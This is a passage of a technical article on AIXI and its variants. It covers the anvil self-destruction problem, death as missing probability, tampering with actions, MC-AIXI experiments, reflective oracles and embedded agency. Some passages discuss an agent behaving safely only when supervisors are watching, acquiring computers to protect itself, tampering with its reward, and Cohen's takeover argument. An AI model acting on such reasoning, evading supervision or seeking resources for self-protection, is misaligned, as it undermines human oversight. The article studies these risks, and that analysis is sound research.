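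The first step holds, but AIXI can avoid an anvil without knowing what computes its choices. It only needs to expect little reward afterwards, and the class of programs it considers includes many in which smashing a certain box makes every later action useless and every later reward 0. As a commenter called Cyan pointed out under Bensinger's post, the programs can simulate whole universes, including ones that continue without the agent.

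Bensinger answers that AIXI would give too little weight to programs that fit the past and then break off. Such a program needs an extra rule for breaking off, so a shorter program will fit the past and continue the same pattern. Xia objects that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor expects 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger grants this but says that an agent's experiences do not count down to its death in this way. Someone hurt by a toaster does not conclude that using it again will end the universe. If AIXI has noticed that its camera lens gets dirty, it might even expect to see better once the camera is gone.

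The argument from program length is weaker than it sounds. A program that simulates the physics of the laboratory and reads AIXI's percepts off a simulated cable needs no extra rule for the anvil, because the cable goes dead when the simulated anvil lands. A program that kept showing the laboratory after that would need an extra rule. However, the first program's output after the anvil lands depends on how it reads a dead cable, and could be zeros, noise or nothing. Nobody has worked out which kind of program would have the most weight.

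### Death as missing probability

Programs that print nothing more have been in AIXI's mixture from the start, and because of them its probabilities can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, read the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying:

$$L_\nu=1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid \text{history},a_t)$$

If no percept arrives, the agent cannot act again, because its policy only chooses actions for histories that end in a percept. They prove that a reward-maximizing agent treats this exactly like entering a state where its reward is 0 forever. So on this reading, AIXI can represent its death as an end to its percepts, without representing the machine that died.

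The 0 for death stays fixed when the designers shift the other rewards. If staying alive gives a reward of 0.5 per step for ten steps, the total is 5, and the agent prefers this to an action that kills it and gives 0. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, the total for staying alive becomes −5, death still gives 0, and the agent chooses death. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where the probabilities add up to 1, this shift would make no difference. Martin and colleagues prove the reversal for an agent that knows its environment and must choose whether to take an action that is certain to kill it. They tentatively suggest using it as a tripwire, so that an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, though they acknowledge that a suicidal agent is also a hazard.

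AIXI has to learn about its environment from experience, and surviving can mislead it about the risk of death. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to two environments that are identical except that one kills it with a probability of 10 percent at each step. After surviving for 20 steps, it favors the safe environment by about 8 to 1. Only its death would be evidence for the dangerous one, and it can't learn after it dies. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually takes goes to zero, whatever the real risk. It can still believe that other paths are deadly, because always staying away from a cliff, for example, gives it no evidence that jumping is safe.

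In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) propose that a program that stops printing may instead be making no prediction, so that the missing probability represents ignorance. They know of no strong argument that it represents a real chance of death. On their reading, the agent considers every way of filling in the missing predictions and values each policy by its worst case.

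When rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst case is 0 forever, so both readings give the same values. In other cases they can lead to different choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has an even chance, each time, of ending the percepts before the reward arrives. The first step's reward is weighted by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and so on. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1. If the end of percepts means death, always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3, so the agent should take action 1. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, the lowest reward in the example. Action 2 then has a value of 4/3, so the agent should take it. The pessimistic rule removes the suicidal reversal, since subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the worst case by the same amount.

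The semimeasure therefore weakens the second step of the anvil argument, but it does not make AIXI reliably treat anvils as dangerous. Whether the semimeasure's missing probability rises when an anvil is overhead depends on the weights of the programs.

### Pain and punishment

Xia suggests teaching AIXI to fear danger by having a person watch it and lower its reward a little whenever it picks up an anvil or wanders near a volcano. AIXI is extremely good at generalizing, so after eight such lessons it should recognize the ninth danger by itself. According to Cole Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop the anvil, on the grounds that people long believed in souls separate from their bodies and mostly managed fine.

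Bensinger replies that rewards can't correct a fatal first mistake, because punishment comes too late once the anvil has landed. Warnings work for dangers that come on gradually and that the designers have foreseen. But a robot that rescues climbers has to work at the edge of a cliff, where one wrong movement can be fatal. AIXI would also be learning what its supervisors think is deadly, and it might notice that punishment comes only when someone's hand is near the button. It would then have a reason to go to the cliff when no one is supervising it. Some human dualists think that damage to the brain impairs the mind but that its complete destruction sets the mind free.

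This is a good case against relying on punishment alone, but much of it also applies to people, who can't learn to avoid fatal falls by having one. Pain, which evolved through a great many deaths, helps protect them, and parents protect their children. Cyan remarked that without supervision, Cyan's own children would have been maimed or killed long ago by this kind of mistake. Bensinger agreed that understanding one's place in the physical world is not enough for safety, and added that the criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a conception of death but eventually arrived at one.

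AIXI might learn roughly what losing all its hardware would mean by losing some of it first. Another commenter, itaibn0, imagined an AIXI that runs on several machines in different cities. Whenever a machine breaks, AIXI can no longer see or act in that city. If its reward falls as a result, it can work out how much reward it would lose if the last machine broke, without ever learning that the machines compute its choices.

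### Learning from tampering

Wyeth came to think that the disagreement with Hutter came from a detail of AIXI's definition. The definition specifies what AIXI does after any history it could have produced itself, but not what it does "off-policy", after a history containing actions it would not have chosen. Such histories arise as soon as somebody interferes with its hardware.

Suppose AIXI chooses "left", an engineer's electrode changes the signal to "right", and the camera shows the robot's arm moving right. The obvious extension of AIXI accepts the recorded action, "right", which matches the arm's movement and leaves nothing to explain. Wyeth compares this agent to someone who watches a foolish friend play a video game and then takes over the controller, without treating the friend's bad moves as evidence about the rules of the game.

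Wyeth's alternative ignores the recorded actions. At each step, it goes back through its percepts from the beginning and recomputes what it would have done:

$$a^*_t=\pi\big(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1}\big)$$

Here π is AIXI's policy. From this agent's perspective, it chose "left" but the arm moved right, and it needs to explain why. After enough harmless experiments, the simplest explanation will involve the electrode, the circuits and the laws of physics. The same laws predict that an anvil would permanently garble its actions, perhaps with a reward of 0 from then on. The agent comes to believe that damage to the computer stops its choices from getting through, but never that the computer makes those choices.

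Wyeth proves a theorem about part of this. Let μ be the environment, and let f be the tampering, a rule that gives the probability of each actual action when the agent intends some other one. Define a larger environment μ_f that takes in the agent's intended action, applies the tampering and passes the result to μ. Then

$$V^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}_{\mu}=V^{\,\pi}_{\mu_f}$$

The left side is the expected reward of the recomputing agent in μ when someone tampers with its actions. The right side is the expected reward of ordinary AIXI in μ_f, where the tampering is part of the environment and nobody interferes with the agent. Any given sequence of percepts is also equally likely for both agents. If the tampering is computable, μ_f is in AIXI's hypothesis class, so AIXI's usual guarantees about prediction apply to it.

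The theorem holds for any deterministic policy, including foolish ones, and shows only that the recomputing agent does as well as AIXI would in μ_f. AIXI can do badly in μ_f too, for instance if its prior is bad. The theorem does not cover anvils, so the step from electrodes to anvils relies on an informal appeal to simplicity: a program that explains the harmless tampering by physics should be short, and it should predict disaster from the anvil. The engineers must also run their experiments before the machine has access to anything heavy enough to destroy it.

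A real machine could only approximate AIXI, and its approximation would improve as it got more computing power. When it recomputed its past choices, it might find that many were worse than what it would choose now. It could attribute those choices to tampering and conclude that more computing power protects it from tampering. Wyeth raises this possibility but has not been able to prove that it would happen. That belief would make the agent better at protecting itself and also give it a motive to acquire computers.

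### Despair and exposed code

Paul Christiano has argued that AIXI might learn enough physics to find that the workings of its computer already explain all the actions it sees itself take. It would then conclude that its choices make no difference, and would act on whatever far-fetched hypotheses still gave them some effect. Wyeth replies that the programs AIXI uses as hypotheses receive its actions as input, so copying an action takes fewer bits than deriving it from the physics of a computer. Wyeth also argues that hypotheses on which nothing AIXI does matters add the same amount to the value of every action, so they don't affect which action it chooses.

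The reply about free input is the stronger of the two. If 99 percent of the weight were on programs that ignore AIXI's choices, those programs would cancel out when AIXI compares actions, but the remaining 1 percent would then determine which action it takes, which is what worries Christiano.

Nate Soares describes a different kind of failure in *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, set in a simulated world where robots can read one another's code. A robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1 and can trade it for cargo worth $100 held by another robot, Omega. Omega agrees only if it finds a certain short program that commits Rob to the trade in Rob's first eight memory registers. If Rob runs AIXItl, it never gets the $100 cargo, however long it trains, because AIXItl controls only the register that holds its output.

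One commenter proposed a repair in which each of AIXItl's actions is a complete new program for the robot, restricted so that it always finishes, and the machine then reloads AIXItl from a protected backup. AIXItl could then write what Omega wants to see. On AIXItl's side of the boundary, the only change is that its actions are longer.

The repair works because the designers knew which part of the machine would matter and put it under AIXItl's control. Soares's second game makes that harder. Rob can cooperate for a payoff of 2, or do a heavy computation to find a way of cheating Omega for a payoff of 3. Omega defects if it feels Rob's computer heating up, which leaves both with 1. AIXItl loses because it can't stop computing. Wyeth considers such cases far-fetched and notes that people would also fail a test that required them to rearrange their own neurons. But any physical computer gives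 off heat, and it will always affect the world in some ways other than through its official actions.

The anvil argument is right that AIXI can't represent the computer behind its choices and that its definition contains no reason to protect that computer. But it doesn't follow that AIXI will destroy the computer, because AIXI can still expect to lose all future reward if it drops the anvil. The choice of universal Turing machine can determine what AIXI does. AIXI therefore isn't guaranteed to protect itself, but nobody has proved that it would destroy itself under a reasonable prior after careful training.

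## Computable approximations and versions of AIXI that include themselves

No program can compute AIXI, so nobody can run it. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, so none of them can contain an exact copy of it either. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is incomputable by assuming the opposite. If a program computed AIXI's actions, another program could use it to create an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever after the first departure. This environment would be one of AIXI's hypotheses, with some weight w that would never fall because its predictions would always be correct. Departing would therefore always be worth at least w, while AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from continuing. AIXI would eventually depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

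Some researchers have responded by simplifying AIXI so that a computer can run it, while others have expanded its hypothesis class to include the agent itself.

### AIXItl

The oldest computable version of AIXI is AIXItl, which limits programs to a length of l bits and a running time of t per step. Ideally, an agent with running time t would be at least as intelligent as every other program with running time t. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, there may be no such agent, and the realistic alternative is to run every program within the limits and use the best output.

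Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate, but it considers only programs for which it has found a proof, within a length limit, that they never overestimate their reward. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* puts the computation time on the order of t · 2ˡ per step, plus a setup time that grows exponentially with the length of the proofs. Here t is the time limit for each program and l is the maximum program length in bits. If l is 100, there are about 10³⁰ programs, and a computer that ran a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to choose one action.

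### MC-AIXI

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes MC-AIXI, an agent that could run on a workstation because it gives up much more of AIXI than AIXItl does. It replaces both the planning and the prediction parts of the AIXI equation.

For learning, it replaces programs with prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit of the history from the last few bits. A small tree might have one rule for histories that end in 1, another for those that end in 00 and a third for those that end in 10. Each rule learns its probability by counting. After a zeros and b ones, it predicts a 1 with probability

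$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

As in Solomonoff's prior, a tree's weight halves with each extra bit of its description. If trees can depend on at most the last three bits, the small tree has the five-bit code 10100, so its weight is 1/32.

The number of trees that look back at most D bits grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ᴰ, but an algorithm called context tree weighting computes the exact mixture of all of them with an amount of work proportional to D. It stores counts for every recent context n and combines them from the longest contexts to the shortest:

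$$P^{n}=\tfrac12\,P^{n}_{\text{count}}+\tfrac12\,P^{n0}P^{n1}$$

In the context-tree weighting formula that MC-AIXI uses, the first term assumes that bits further back make no difference, so one tally of zeros and ones is enough. The second term splits the context according to the next bit back. Actions are part of the context, but the agent never predicts them, so MC-AIXI keeps AIXI's Cartesian boundary between agent and environment.

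MC-AIXI plans by sampling possible futures instead of going through them all. It picks an action, draws a percept from the mixture, picks another action, and so on up to the horizon. It then uses the total reward to update the running average of every action along the way. The next simulation favors actions with high averages or few trials. After a set number of simulations, usually 500, the agent takes the action with the highest average. With unlimited simulations, this would give the same answer as exhaustive planning.

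AIXI explores when it expects the information gained to lead to more reward. MC-AIXI plans too few steps ahead to predict this reliably, so Veness and colleagues made it act at random, very often at first and then less and less. They trained the agent on eight small games and measured its average reward per step with the random actions turned off. For comparison, they tested a simpler planner that averages the simulated rewards for each first action but builds no search tree.

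| Game | Difficulty | Steps of experience | MC-AIXI | Simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | four cells that look alike | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | some cells look alike | 2,500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | unreliable clues about which door is safe | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | must listen while sitting, then stand up | 50,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | sixteen cells that look alike | 25,000 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
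| Tic-tac-toe | opponent moves at random | 500,000 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | opponent repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | opponent plays an optimal strategy | 5,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

These scores are optimal or close to it. In Kuhn poker, a game with a three-card deck, the best possible average is 1/18, or about 0.056. Tree search made a large difference only in Extended Tiger, so most of the games tested learning more than planning. MC-AIXI matched or beat two other general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ. However, Veness and colleagues had to write their own version of U-Tree, and Active-LZ was too slow for tic-tac-toe.

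The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent moves through a 17 × 17 maze that it can't see in full, with four ghosts that chase it when it comes close. At each step it receives 16 bits that indicate adjacent walls, ghosts and food in its line of sight, the smell of food nearby, and whether a power pill is in effect. The agent loses 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall, and 50 for getting caught. It gains 10 for eating a food pellet and 100 for clearing the maze. Even without counting the different rewards, an exhaustive search four steps ahead would have about 5 × 10²¹ branches.

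MC-AIXI learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and its score rose with more experience and more simulations. It did not learn to hunt ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts nearby. These failures are unsurprising, since the agent plans only four steps ahead and remembers fewer than four steps (each step adds 26 bits to the history, and the trees look back 96 bits).

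This was an impressive amount for a general learner to pick up from raw bits at the time, though the games are tiny by today's standards. The experiment shows that AIXI's combination of a simplicity-weighted mixture and planning can guide the design of a working agent, but it provides little evidence about how AIXI itself would behave. For example, a short program can give a reward at every step whose number is prime. AIXI's mixture includes that program, but no tree with a bounded memory can represent it. Such a tree also can't represent a camera pointed at a box, or a computer under an anvil. MC-AIXI might find a way to tamper with its reward by chance and repeat it, but it could not work one out in advance, so its good behavior in these games is no evidence about wireheading or the anvil problem.

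### Training networks toward universal prediction

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to get closer to Solomonoff's mixture by training neural networks on the output of random programs. With enough capacity and perfect training, a network that minimizes its average prediction loss on this data should make the same predictions as the mixture of those programs. The team generated programs in a seven-instruction language, ran each for up to 1,000 steps and kept at most 256 symbols of its output.

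Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on data from random suffix trees, for which context tree weighting is the best possible predictor. The largest Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) matched it, so training alone produced the kind of prediction that Veness and colleagues had programmed by hand. On the random programs, larger networks did better, and some of what they learned carried over to other tasks, slightly improving accuracy on algorithmic puzzles such as reversing strings. But the Transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the length they had trained on. Grau-Moya and colleagues do not claim that their networks are universal.

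*From AGI to ASI* applies a similar idea to language models, describing their pretraining as universal compression with limited resources. Prediction and compression are closely related because a symbol that a model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, and pretraining minimizes this same quantity. On this view, a pretrained model roughly approximates the learning half of AIXI, and planning has to be added.

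*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good compression doesn't show that a model weights hypotheses by program length. An ordinary compressor looks for statistical patterns. It treats the digits of pi as noise because they have no obvious statistical pattern, even though a very short program can generate them. The paper is right that low loss doesn't prove such weighting, but it leaves open how much a particular network has learned beyond statistics.

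*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Sterkenburg's 2018 finding that no computable approximation has any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties, a limit that training cannot remove. One way to see the problem is that, for any computable predictor, another program can run it and always print the bit to which the predictor assigns lower probability.

A network might still be close enough to the ideal for practical purposes. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove that a small gap in training loss guarantees a small increase in error on average across environments, but not in each one. Suppose a network's expected loss per sequence is within 0.001 bits of the ideal, and a particular opening has a probability of one in a billion. After that opening, the network could make a million predictions no better than coin flips and stay within the margin.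 In an environment that always starts with this opening, it could make all of those bad predictions. Developers can reduce the danger by training more on rare cases that matter, but they have to know which cases those are.

### An agent without a world model

AIXI, MC-AIXI and a language model with added planning all predict what the world will do. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines an agent called AIQI that predicts only its own future reward. For each possible action, AIQI estimates how much reward it will collect over a fixed number of steps if it takes that action and then behaves as usual. It takes the action with the highest estimate, except that it occasionally picks one at random.

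Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's expected reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible from then on. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee this for small margins. AIQI is worse than AIXI at learning from another agent's records, because it learns what that agent's actions led to given how that agent went on to behave, while AIXI can use the records to work out what it should do itself.

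Cohen's takeover argument assumes that an agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from. AIQI has no explicit hypotheses of this kind, but that may not make it safer. To predict its reward correctly when someone holds a sheet of paper in front of the camera, it must have learned much the same thing about the source of its reward in another form.

AIQI's guarantee holds only if one of its hypotheses predicts the rewards correctly, but those rewards depend on AIQI's own behavior, which depends on its hypotheses.

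### When two AIXIs meet

Game theorists say that an agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some probability to what is actually true. AIXI's beliefs contain one whenever its environment is computable. But if two AIXIs play a game, each is part of the other's environment, and neither environment is computable. The theorem that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth then no longer applies.

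Adding AIXI to the hypothesis class doesn't solve this, because the best agent for the larger class is a new agent that is harder to compute than anything in that class, and so is again outside it. Weaker agents have the same difficulty. Two copies of MC-AIXI would each face an opponent whose choices depend on its whole history, and no suffix tree of bounded depth can represent such an opponent.

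In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor of MIRI found a class of programs that contains its own best agent, by giving every program access to a reflective oracle. The oracle takes a program, which may itself consult the oracle, and a number p, and answers whether the program will output 1 with probability above p. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

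The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above ½, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A definite answer would always be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's rules.

Reflective AIXI considers every program that can use the oracle, including all ordinary programs. It can also use the oracle to compare the expected rewards of its actions, so it is one of these programs. Two reflective AIXIs that share an oracle can therefore represent each other exactly. This gives their beliefs a grain of truth, but they can still play badly, because a bad prior can keep a Bayesian agent from ever trying a better strategy. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that agents that use Thompson sampling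 do better and eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing strategy alone.

They also proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. A computer can search for answers to a growing list of questions and check them by running the programs for longer and longer. If a set of answers breaks the rules, the computer eventually detects this and tries another. The answer to any given question therefore changes only finitely many times. Wyeth and Hutter note that this is a stronger computability result than any known for the original AIXI when it must choose exactly the best action. They consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agency.

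However, the rules allow many different oracles. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above ½, then does whatever the oracle predicts. The oracle can answer yes, no or at random, and each answer is consistent with what the program then does. Similarly, if two agents are rewarded for driving on the same side of the road, they may both drive on the left under one oracle and on the right under another. Somebody has to choose the oracle, just as somebody has to choose AIXI's universal Turing machine. Agents with different oracles are no longer guaranteed to be able to represent each other.

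### Predicting one's own actions

Reflective AIXI can model other agents like itself, but it does not have to predict its own future actions. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, has beliefs about its own policy as well as its environment. It uses these beliefs to predict how it will behave later, then takes the action that looks best given that prediction. The original proof that Self-AIXI learns to act well relied on assumptions that Wyeth criticized as unjustified. Kim and Lee show that occasional random actions make those assumptions unnecessary, provided the agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth.

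A more direct approach is to feed the whole history, both actions and percepts, into Solomonoff's mixture. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter were apparently the first to analyze it in detail. They call the agent joint AIXI. It cannot compute its own choices in advance, so its actions may follow no pattern it can learn. To allow for this, Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the actions.

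Their test environment is as simple as possible, with each percept a copy of the action just taken. They prove that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will be a copy. Ordinary AIXI does learn this, because it doesn't try to explain the actions.

The failure disappears in deterministic environments if the mixture is normalized by scaling up the probabilities of the possible next symbols so that they add to 1. Joint AIXI then learns to predict the percepts whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to random environments. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause the failure itself, so the failure does not show that a deployed version would fail.

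In joint AIXI, a hypothesis that predicted the agent's actions well gains weight as a theory of the world, so the agent's own choices become evidence about the rest of the world. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google build on this idea in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents have beliefs about whole universes, each consisting of the agent's policy and its environment, and reflective oracles ensure that the true universe is among those the agent considers.

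The consequences are clearest in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one agent. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the agent takes the other's choice as fixed, it always gets 1 more by defecting. An agent may instead treat its own choice as evidence of the other's. If it thinks the other will make the same choice with probability p, it expects 2p from cooperating and 3 − 2p from defecting, so it cooperates when p is above ¾.

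A simplicity prior encourages this reasoning, because a universe with two copies of one program takes fewer bits to describe than a universe with two unrelated programs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. They also prove that their agents settle into behavior that is nearly optimal given the agents' beliefs. But those beliefs could be wrong about choices the agents never make. For example, an agent that always cooperates gets no direct evidence of what would happen if it defected.

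### What remains outside

These versions make progress on decision theory, the first of Demski and Garrabrant's four problems, because the agent's model can predict the agent's own actions. They make much less progress on embedded world-models. Their guarantees assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true and that the agent can compute with all of them, but a real agent is smaller than its world and has no exactly true hypothesis.

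Unlimited computation also removes most of the problem of self-improvement. Reflective AIXI already makes the best use of its information, so it gains nothing from faster hardware or a smarter successor. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation and leave open how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement. The theory is also of little use for studying subsystem alignment, because an agent with unlimited computation can compute its answer directly and does not need to start a search process that might develop goals of its own.

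In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went much further. In the most radical of their models, a single machine computes the whole universe, and the agent is just some of the data in that machine's memory. The agent's computation therefore takes place inside the world, which can overwrite it. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.
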